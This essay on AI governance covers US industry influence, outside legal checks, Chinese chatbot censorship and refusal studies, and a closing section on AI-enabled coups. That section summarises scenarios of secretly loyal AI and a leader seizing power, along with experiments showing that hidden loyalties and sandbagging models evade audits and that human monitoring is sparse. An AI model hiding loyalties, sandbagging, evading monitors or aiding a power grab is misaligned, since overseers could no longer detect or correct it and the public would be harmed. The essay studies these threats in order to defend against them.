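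The strongest evidence of industry influence concerns chips. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues also describe a Commerce Department investigation of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer that officials suspected of smuggling. Commerce agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and it then went to the Justice Department. That may have been an ordinary referral, and the department says it followed procedure. The export decision is clearer evidence of influence, since the industry lobbied for a policy and then got it. Whether the decision went against the public interest is disputed, since supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

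Some evidence also counts against capture. A government that simply served AI developers would not have declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk or issued the order against Mythos and Fable. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump has taken control of model releases without authority from Congress. If that is right, the companies' dependence on Trump may explain the accord as much as their influence over him does. An executive whose next model needs informal approval has a good reason to sign what the president wants. The public can lose out either way, because a few executives and officials settle the terms in private.

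### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Amodei wants much stricter rules than the accord's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law for frontier developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

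Sacks's argument has respectable theoretical support, since Stigler expected industries to seek barriers to new competitors, among other favours. If complying with the law cost each developer $20 million a year, to use an invented figure, the expense would be negligible for Anthropic, which takes in billions of dollars a quarter, but would consume half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $40 million a year. Evaluators and officials would also get to know the large companies best, and might treat those companies' practices as the standard for everyone.

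Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as California does with the heaviest duties in its law. The waiting period would also hurt the leading companies more than those behind them. If developers not covered by the law kept working, a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up half to three-quarters of the best closed models' four-month lead over open-weight ones. A company that cared only about its market position would probably not have asked for the waiting period.

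Weak rules can favour large companies as well. Under the accord, the signatories will set industry standards at meetings that newcomers have no right to attend. The unpublished review framework gives an advantage to developers that helped edit it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) found that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. Sacks's argument about motives also applies to his own side, because the light regulation he prefers suits many technology investors.

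A company's record over time is better evidence of its sincerity than any single proposal. Amodei proposed mandatory third-party testing in June, in response to Trump's executive order, and Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025. But in 2024 Anthropic asked California to amend an earlier bill, SB 1047, to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Amodei now wants the federal government to have a power of that kind. He may have concluded that the models have become more dangerous, or he may have changed his position because Anthropic is now much richer and better able to afford regulation.

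The best evidence would be what companies ask for in private. Sacks's charge would be much less convincing if Anthropic's edits to the review framework did not weaken it, and hard to answer if they removed duties that Amodei supports in public. Anthropic could publish its edits. The same comparison matters for OpenAI, whose president signed the accord in September while helping to fund a campaign against state regulation. He may sincerely want one federal law, which would make his position consistent, but that would be easier to believe if he also supported a specific and demanding one.

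Motive matters less for deciding whether to pass the law, because legislators can adopt a self-interested company's good idea and remove the parts that protect the company from competition. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other nonprofits asked for something close to this: binding standards set by the government rather than the companies, independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Amodei's plan is close to the first two requests, but the nonprofits would still want officials, not Anthropic, to write the details.

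### What outsiders can compel

Governments and courts already have some powers that do not depend on a company's consent. These powers differ mainly in whether they can be used to stop a model or only to obtain information about it.

| Check | Who can use it | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | European Commission | Documents, access to a model for testing, restriction or withdrawal from the EU market, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
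| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | California's attorney general | Published safety plans and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Lawsuit of 12 November 2026 | A court in San Francisco | Internal documents, and an order to stop if the plaintiffs win |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. A fine of 3% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue would be about $560 million, which the company could afford. Losing the EU market would hurt it far more. But the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so the Commission may have little power over a dangerous unreleased model. It also cannot make a company withdraw a model from users in the United States.

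SB 53 fills part of that gap. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law also prohibits false statements about these risks, which brings safety reporting, once voluntary, closer to accountability in Bovens's sense. But it doesn't let California block a release, and a $1 million fine is trivial for these companies.

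The law's protection for whistleblowers may matter more than its fines. Developers are barred from punishing covered employees who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass its reports to their directors at least every quarter. But the law covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon might not qualify.

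The plaintiffs in the lawsuit make the broadest demand. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal (2026). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI. A judge could in principle order the companies to stop. The plaintiffs first have to show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property, though California's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by spending its own resources to counter an unfair practice. Judges will probably also be reluctant to halt an industry under a general consumer law. Even an unsuccessful suit could reveal internal documents if it lasts long enough. It could also make executives more cautious about discussing risks in public,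 since the plaintiffs are using such warnings against the companies.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their request avoids a problem with resignations such as Coxon's, which slow only one company and may help its competitors. The letter is not binding, and unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, the signatories did not threaten to resign together. Because developers would struggle to replace them, they have more power than most petitioners, but only if they are willing to leave.

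Congress will have another way to get information in January, when Democrats take over committees that can issue subpoenas. Several incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House, according to Lau and colleagues. The committees could demand the drafts of the review framework, the companies' edits, and any correspondence about the accord. Witnesses may resist and the White House may claim executive privilege, so the documents could take months or years to arrive.

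## China: a ruling party's control over chatbots and developers

Since 2023 China has required developers to test public chatbots and register them with the government before release. No US federal law requires this. The Chinese rules cover privacy, discrimination and false information, but they also forbid answers that threaten the Communist Party's rule. The party directs the regulator and the courts, and it has other ways to influence developers' owners and staff. Its control is weakest over open-weight models once they leave the country, which are also China's biggest AI success abroad.

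### How a chatbot reaches the Chinese public

The main rules are interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023. Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) translates Article 4 as requiring services to "adhere to the core socialist values", twelve official ideals ranging from prosperity and democracy to patriotism. The article's prohibitions are more specific and include incitement to subvert state power, separatism and harm to the nation's image. The last is vague enough that a cautious developer will block more than the law requires.

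The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can use an unregistered model internally. For a public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people, the process is roughly this:

1. The developer filters its training data, trains the model and tests the answers against its own banks of questions.
2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which can put its own questions to the model.
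3. The CAC's national office reviews the application and, if satisfied, adds the service to a public list.
4. After release, the developer monitors what users ask and what the model answers, and the CAC can order changes.

An app built on a registered model goes through a simpler procedure. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

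The CAC enforces these rules. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes a campaign from April to July 2025 in which the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and others got better at blocking politically sensitive content. But the government has made concessions to the industry. The first draft of the measures would have required government review of every model and threatened fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*. The final version covers only public services and drops that fine, though other laws still provide penalties.

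Later rules deal with narrower risks. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that in March 2026 regulators required ethics committees for some AI work. Rules for companion chatbots took effect on 15 July and ban content that encourages suicide, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*.

### The numbers in the testing standard

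A national standard, in effect since November 2025, sets pass marks for these duties. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation published by a Georgetown University research centre, lists 31 risks that developers must test for. Eight come under socialist values, a heading that includes subversion, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations, seven concern the rights of others, and two concern the reliability of services such as medical advice.

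| What the developer tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
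| Questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Before collecting data from any source, such as a website, developers must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing the chatbot's answers, with at least 50 for each political risk, and update it every month. They must also keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and update it every week. If users keep entering prohibited content, developers must suspend them after a limit that the developers set.

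A developer cannot pass by training its model to refuse all political questions instead of giving acceptable answers. The model may refuse no more than 15 in a sample of 300 questions it should answer, which include ones about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter, so the developer has to change the model itself.

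DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard. American developers also edited the White House's framework for reviewing models, but that framework remains secret, whereas China published its standard. In its introduction, CSET questions whether China can enforce the stricter requirements, given how fiercely its developers compete and how quickly they release new models.

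### What the models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, up to 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. Models from OpenAI and Meta refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. Chinese models also gave completely wrong answers more often, about 22% of the time for DeepSeek, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

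The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology alone cannot explain it. ChatGLM, the least restrictive of the Chinese models, came out before the measures took effect. But it also had academic origins, and Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Most of the models they tested date from 2023.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used newer models and a design that isolates the effect of mentioning China. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The Chinese models were DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max, and the American ones were two GPT models, Claude and Gemini. These are the shares of English requests they refused:

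| Models | Set in China | Set abroad | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 24% of requests just to express support. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could mobilise people. The models were stricter about criticism, refusing 42% of requests that criticised a government without mobilising anyone. Three of the four models could usually tell criticism from mobilisation when asked to classify the requests, so their refusals did not come from confusing the two.

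In Chinese, outright refusals depended much less on whether the request mentioned China. The models deflected in 23% of political answers in Chinese, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. A study that counts only refusals will therefore understate censorship in Chinese. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, measured agreement with party talking points and found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI works for a rival government, but its finding fits the academic evidence that censorship in Chinese goes beyond refusals.

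### Filters in the app and training in the weights

A chatbot may withhold an answer because a separate filter blocks it or because the model itself has learned not to give it. People abroad who download the model's weights can run it without the company's filters, but any refusals learned in training remain.

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied the filters of five apps by reading the data passing between the apps' servers and a browser. In March 2025 they sent each app 80 sensitive questions in English and in two Chinese scripts, repeating each version five times. Baidu's app blocked 78% of the 240 versions at least once, Kimi 49%, DeepSeek 37%, Qwen 26% and ByteDance's Doubao 6%. Doubao can still censor questions that its filter lets through, because its model can refuse or deflect them.

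Some filters blocked a question before it reached the model. Others scanned the answer as the model generated it and then removed it from the screen. When asked who leads China, Qwen's model correctly named Xi Jinping, but the user saw a warning about inappropriate content. The filters were inconsistent. Of 349 questions blocked at the answer stage, only 29 were blocked in all five attempts.

Such filters can affect work that has nothing to do with politics. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Such refusals were rare, at 18 of 23,736 attempts with Chinese models in the main results. They also depended on which company hosted the model, because using the model through an intermediary could avoid the developer's filter.

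Other restrictions remain in the downloaded weights. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored but three American models treated as safe. R1 answered 97% of them with a stock response favourable to China and openly refused the other 3%. It also skipped the written reasoning that normally precedes its answers. The researchers chose these prompts because R1 censored them, so the figures describe the form of its censorship rather than how common it is.

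*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found a pattern of internal activity associated with Chinese government positions in a DeepSeek model and Qwen3. Training data may produce some of this activity without any order from the CAC. Fortune (2026) reported that a study in Nature found more than three million Chinese-language documents linked to state media in a dataset that developers use to train models. Claude and GPT models could also reproduce distinctive phrases from such material. The party's control of Chinese media may therefore affect foreign chatbots that no Chinese regulator has reviewed.

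### Party committees, money, travel and chips

The party also has influence inside the companies. Its constitution calls for a party branch in any organisation with at least three party members, and company law obliges firms to support the branch's activities. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance all have party committees. In a private company, a committee gives officials a direct channel to managers and staff, though it usually has no formal vote on products.

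State bodies also hold small stakes with special rights, known as golden shares. In 2021 a state-backed company part-owned by a CAC investment fund took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. The other two directors can outvote the one it appoints, but they have good reason to listen because the CAC also decides whether Doubao can operate.

Company heads know that disagreeing openly with the government can harm them. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, and he then largely disappeared from public view for months.

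Officials can also restrict people's movements. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and other outlets reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. These accounts relied on unnamed sources. The case of Manus, an AI agent developed by a company that began in China, is better documented. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal the next month. The Financial Times later reported that two of Manus's founders could not leave China. In April 2026 the state planning commission prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it, even though the company had moved its headquarters to Singapore.

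Chip policy gives the government influence over what developers can train. In September 2025 the CAC reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, part of a broader effort to favour domestic suppliers. DeepSeek has been adapting its software to Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. This serves the state's goal of self-sufficiency but may delay DeepSeek, which could work faster with Nvidia's hardware. US export controls also limit which chips Chinese developers can use.

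### Beijing's case for control

Article 3 of the interim measures promises equal attention to "development and security". Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that countries should respect one another's sovereignty and not use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. On this view, a government cannot leave private companies in charge of a technology that hundreds of millions of people use, because the companies might spread false rumours or ethnic hatred.

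Part of this argument is strong. Many of the 31 risks, including fraudulent business practices, discrimination and breaches of privacy, would concern any government. Public rules can also be better than an owner's private preferences, such as those that may have influenced Grok. Liu and colleagues found that American models restrict some political requests too. American companies chose those restrictions without any vote.

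Several of the rules protect the government from the people it governs. Protecting the public does not require a chatbot to refuse help with a peaceful petition, or to describe a dissident as a Japanese scientist. These rules may also harm the government, because leaders learn about corruption and failed policies from criticism. Liu and colleagues point out that this information is lost when a model refuses criticism along with mobilisation. The government could reply that stability is worth some excessive caution, and many Chinese citizens may agree. But they cannot test that claim by voting for a party that would change the rules, and the models are especially likely to refuse to help with a campaign for such a change.

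### Open weights and commercial interests

Once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, the CAC cannot recall them. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. CAISI wrote in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. That applies to safeguards against cyberattacks as well as to censorship.

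Retraining takes effort, though, and many users will use the model as downloaded. Pan and Xu warn that foreign companies could unknowingly spread censorship when they build on Chinese models. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes and the recommended setup uses 64 or more AI chips. Most people will therefore use a copy hosted by a company, which decides whether to add or remove restrictions.

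The influence of these models depends partly on how close they are to the best closed ones, and estimates of the gap vary:

- Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put it at about 4.4 months on data up to 1 September 2026.
- A later Epoch AI comparison found a gap of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware reports that tighter limits on chips and on copying American models' answers could widen the gap to nine.
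- The engineer Sebastian Raschka found that most leading open-weight models were two to six months behind when released, according to HeadTopics. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

These estimates use different tests and models, so they do not show a clear trend. They suggest that a foreign user who chooses a Chinese model gets one that is months rather than years behind the leading models, usually at a much lower price.

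Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of American developers at 15.8%, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models there (existing models that users had trained further) were based on Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to hundreds of models, seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 came from Chinese developers. But popularity does not bring in much money, as closed models took 96% of OpenRouter's model revenue between May and September 2025.

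The state wants this success, which gives developers some bargaining power. A chatbot that refused too much would lose customers at home and abroad, and strict rules could slow an industry that Beijing considers strategic. Local governments also have money at stake. State-backed funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu have invested in Z.ai, whose shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. Cities compete to attract AI companies with subsidies and cheap computing power, and a city that has invested in a developer has a reason to help it register. These interests may explain why the CAC regulates the industry closely without stopping its rapid releases, though they don't amount to political opposition.

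### Courts, press, resignations and rivals

Chinese courts have ruled against AI companies, but they work under the party's leadership and so offer little protection against it. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI service liable for producing images of the Japanese superhero Ultraman without permission. But a ruling like Judge Lin's, which found that senior officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, would be extraordinary in China.

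Journalists can investigate products and business disputes, but officials can have their articles removed. Naseh and colleagues built their tests partly from an archive of 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. Foreign newspapers can publish what Chinese ones cannot, as they did with the travel restrictions. However, most people in China cannot easily read these newspapers.

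Resignations put pressure on companies more than on the state. An engineer who dislikes a manager's decision can join one of many competitors, but they all need the same regulator's approval. A public protest like Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic would also be much riskier if it criticised the party, and travel restrictions could make it harder to leave the country afterwards.

Chinese users can choose between rival suppliers on price and quality, but every registered chatbot has to follow the same political rules, and China blocks ChatGPT. A Chinese developer also could not easily refuse the government the way Anthropic refused the Pentagon, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

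Chinese developers are accountable in Bovens's sense, because the CAC can question them, demand changes and close their services. Most American developers face less accountability than this. But the CAC answers to the party's leaders, and the public cannot remove either of them. A programmer in Beijing can download DeepSeek's weights and retrain the model to discuss Tiananmen, as Perplexity did, but could not lawfully offer the retrained model to the Chinese public.

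## AI-enabled coups: the scenario of a complete seizure of power

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power by a small group that uses AI in place of the human supporters a coup has always needed. There is no public evidence that anyone has attempted one, and today's AI probably could not carry one out. The most detailed account of the danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI developers are most likely to stage such a coup, and that it could succeed even in an established democracy.

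### The argument in five premises

Forethought's case rests on five claims:

1. Taking and holding power requires many people's cooperation. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out decisions, and engineers and other workers have to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse.
2. AI will become able to do these jobs. The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots that replace soldiers. In 2025, many researchers and industry leaders thought this plausible within five to ten years.
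3. Armies, governments and companies will adopt such AI, partly because their competitors do.
4. Whoever controls the AI does not have to earn its loyalty, as leaders have to earn people's.
5. Present rules, security measures and oversight would not stop a leader who wanted to misuse it.

If all five are true, one person could take over a state without persuading anyone to help.

People's reluctance to help has often failed to prevent coups. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, sometimes with only a few battalions. This protection works best in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A coup also needs a few thousand people to take part and millions to keep working afterwards instead of going on strike. Robot soldiers could replace the first group long before AI could replace the second, so there might be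 a period when somebody could seize a capital but would still need the country's people to run it.

The argument applies whether or not developers can reliably make AI do what they want. If they can, they can make it serve one person. Otherwise, AI that only pretends to obey might help with a coup and later take power itself.

### Three risk factors

The simplest danger is AI that openly obeys one leader. Forethought describes a scenario in which an army hurriedly buys robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. In another, a company has AI systems that work as engineers and obey any legal instruction, because managers thought stricter ethical limits would hurt productivity. Neither scenario requires deception. Leaders have legitimate authority, so a demand for obedient AI can sound reasonable.

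A secret loyalty is harder to notice. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the term when somebody has intentionally made a model serve a particular person or organisation without telling its operators, auditors or users. The loyalty may be narrow, meaning the model acts on it only in specific circumstances, or broad, meaning it constantly looks for chances to help that person or organisation. Grok 4's tendency to check Elon Musk's opinions somewhat resembled a narrow loyalty, though xAI apparently had not intended it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge that current models lack the awareness and agency for a broad loyalty but may soon acquire them.

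Forethought considers a developer's own executives the most likely culprits because they control training. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a forum post, adds foreign governments. Its author expects several of them to have covert insiders at frontier developers by the time AI does most of the research.

The third risk factor is exclusive access to abilities that could decide a struggle for power. One developer might pull far ahead, or a few executives might keep the strongest internal models for themselves. The restricted releases of 2026 were a mild form of such exclusive access, but rival developers had models with similar hacking skills within months.

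Each factor makes the others more likely. If the AI systems that do a company's engineering openly obey its chief executive, the executive could order them to make the next models secretly loyal, and no employee would have to know. Exclusive access to the best AI would also help the executive hide the loyalty from auditors who have weaker tools.

### Project Prometheus, step by step

One of Forethought's scenarios combines all three. Its central figure, Nathan Reeves, runs a government AI project called Prometheus. The second column lists people and systems that could have stopped him.

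| What happens | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into one project and gives Reeves very broad authority. | Congress, by refusing the money or insisting on a board and outside overseers who could overrule him |
| Reeves gradually replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him. | The researchers, by refusing to hand over their work or by warning Congress |
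| He fears that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon. An AI adviser that only he can use proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. | The adviser, if its training had taught it to refuse; anyone who could read its records |
| His AI workforce carries out the plan. | The AI workforce, by refusing; colleagues whose approval he needed |
| Outside testers find nothing, because the project is far ahead of everyone else. | Testers with equally capable AI and full access to the training records |
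| The military adopts the project's drones, tanks and communications. | The Pentagon, by also buying from other developers and keeping enough human troops |
| The president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power. Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. | Officers with an off-switch that did not depend on the AI |

Reeves distrusts other people with the technology and then finds that he has the means to stop them, though he did not start out wanting to rule. Forethought thinks many leaders would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity arose, so even safeguards that a determined plotter could remove might prevent most attempts.

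If each of the seven safeguards against Reeves failed half the time, independently of the others, all seven would fail in less than 1% of cases (0.5⁷). But the researchers are the people most likely to notice the later steps, and Reeves removes them early. If each of the last five safeguards failed nine times in ten without them, he would succeed about 15% of the time (0.5² × 0.9⁵). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the other safeguards may depend on the researchers.

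### What AI researchers can still prevent

In 2023 OpenAI's staff forced the board to reinstate Sam Altman by threatening to leave. Researchers could use the same threat against a chief executive who misused the company's AI, as long as the company could not manage without them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) gathers figures on how much of the researchers' work AI has taken over, most of which come from the companies themselves.

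| Work | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Claude writes over 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase | Set goals and check some of the results |
| Carrying out research | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February; OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each human workday | Supervise, correct and approve the work, including the part that Claude leads |
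| Checking what AI agents do | AI monitors screen nearly all of it | Read about 50 transcripts a week at Anthropic |
| Approving large training runs and releases | Makes no final decisions | Executives, senior scientists and safety committees decide |

The 90% figure makes the staff look more replaceable than they are. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August, but its Claude sessions are waiting for human input around 80% of the time. METR, an independent evaluator, studied the company from August to October and, according to Globaia's summary, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because AI was helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor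 without people. If most of its researchers left, Anthropic could keep selling its existing models for a while but would probably struggle to build better ones.

Researchers can also protect the public by noticing what their company is doing, but this protection is already weaker. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read only 50 of these, at most one in a million. An executive could exploit this without replacing the whole staff. A secret project would need only enough agents to do the work and a way to keep colleagues from looking at it, although METR's findings suggest that present agents would still need expert help with the hardest parts.

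People may also approve work without properly judging it. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people's AI agents had secretly been told to favour one option, and people picked that option 86% of the time. Some would presumably have picked it anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence, but the result fits Aghion and Tirole's account of how superiors come to approve what better-informed subordinates propose.

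Researchers may lose their bargaining power as AI takes over their work. Frontier developers expect AI to run the whole research process by 2027 or 2028, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Companies have often been too optimistic about their own products, but Claude's share of research leadership rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Forethought recommends that separate human teams control different stages of development even when AI could do all of it. Employees would be wise to demand such rules now, while a threat to resign could still influence their employers.

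### Whether auditors can find a hidden loyalty

If employees no longer see how a model became loyal to someone, auditors would have to discover the loyalty by examining the model or its training records. Three recent experiments tested how well auditors can find things that researchers have hidden in a model.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used three sizes of a small open-weight model, each loyal to the same politician in narrow circumstances. They questioned each model with five techniques, collecting 30 answers per technique, then repeated the test with auditors who knew more about what to look for. When auditors didn't know the politician's name, the detection rate was 0%, even if they knew the circumstances in which the model would act. An AI agent that devised its own tests could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones either.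 When auditors knew the name, the highest detection rate was 17%. Screening the training data worked better than questioning the finished model.

Even a rate of 17% is useful, because about five answers in 30 revealed the loyalty and one might be enough to start an investigation. It is harder to guess whom the model serves, though for a frontier model the obvious suspects are fairly few, starting with the developer's chief executive and the head of state. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, argue that a loyalty to someone in particular gives defenders something specific to look for. Auditors could list likely beneficiaries and compare how the model treats each of them with how it treats similar people. This test would miss a beneficiary who is not on the list.

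In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of hidden behaviours. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was correct. It succeeded 35.5% of the time by chatting with the models and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts. On the hardest group of models, its average success rate across tools was 22.2%. The auditor was a small model, so a stronger one might do better. But allowing ten guesses made success easier, and some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, whereas a political loyalty might not.

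A model could also help a plotter by hiding its abilities from outsiders, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which one team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which hid abilities during tests, and another team tried to identify those two. After 160 hours, the second team had classified only one model correctly. It had wrongly flagged all three normal models and missed one of the sandbagging ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, while random guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

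In the same experiment, training on a single correct answer restored the full abilities of both models that had been hiding them, so the auditors could undo the concealment more easily than they could detect it. A secret loyalty might not be so easy to remove. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as an open problem how to remove a loyalty without knowing what activates it.

All three experiments used models well behind the frontier, and researchers planted each secret for the test. A real plotter inside a company might have far more money and skill, while real auditors might have months and full access to the company's records. The results still show that a clean report from auditors who only questioned the finished model is weak evidence that it has no hidden loyalty.

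### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Forethought proposes sharing powerful AI capabilities so that nobody has them alone. Nearly everyone would get access to strategic advice, people who protect critical systems would get hacking tools first, and employees and auditors would get AI research tools. Several government bodies would oversee AI that designs weapons. But access to a model is of little use without the computing power to run it. A chief executive who can run a million copies of a model has a huge advantage over an auditor who can run ten copies of it.

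Audits of the training process could catch what questioning misses. Auditors would examine the training data, the code and a record of who changed what, and compare digital fingerprints of the weights to check that nobody had altered the model later. Banerjee and Aarne would add stronger security during development and live monitoring afterwards. They want the US government to test these defences with staged attacks, because they doubt that market incentives alone will lead to enough research.

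Such audits are limited because the company decides what auditors see. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent one so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted. A planned check of how much computing power went to safety was also dropped partway through. Companies may have good commercial and security reasons for secrecy, but a dishonest executive could give the same reasons. Someone who controls training could also tamper with the company's monitoring tools, so *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to get their tools from an independent source.

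For military AI, Forethought suggests several limits:

- Weapons should refuse illegal orders.
- No single person should command enough of them to stage a coup.
- Several developers should supply the underlying AI.
- People should be able to shut the weapons down through a switch that does not rely on the AI's judgement.
- More tentatively, autonomous weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens.

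These limits would offer more protection if the armed forces wanted them, but commanders value obedience, and whoever sets such a rule can usually change it. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, a developer that trains such refusals into its models also risks exclusion. Congress could solve that problem by writing the refusals into law, so that a supplier that included them would not be defying the government.

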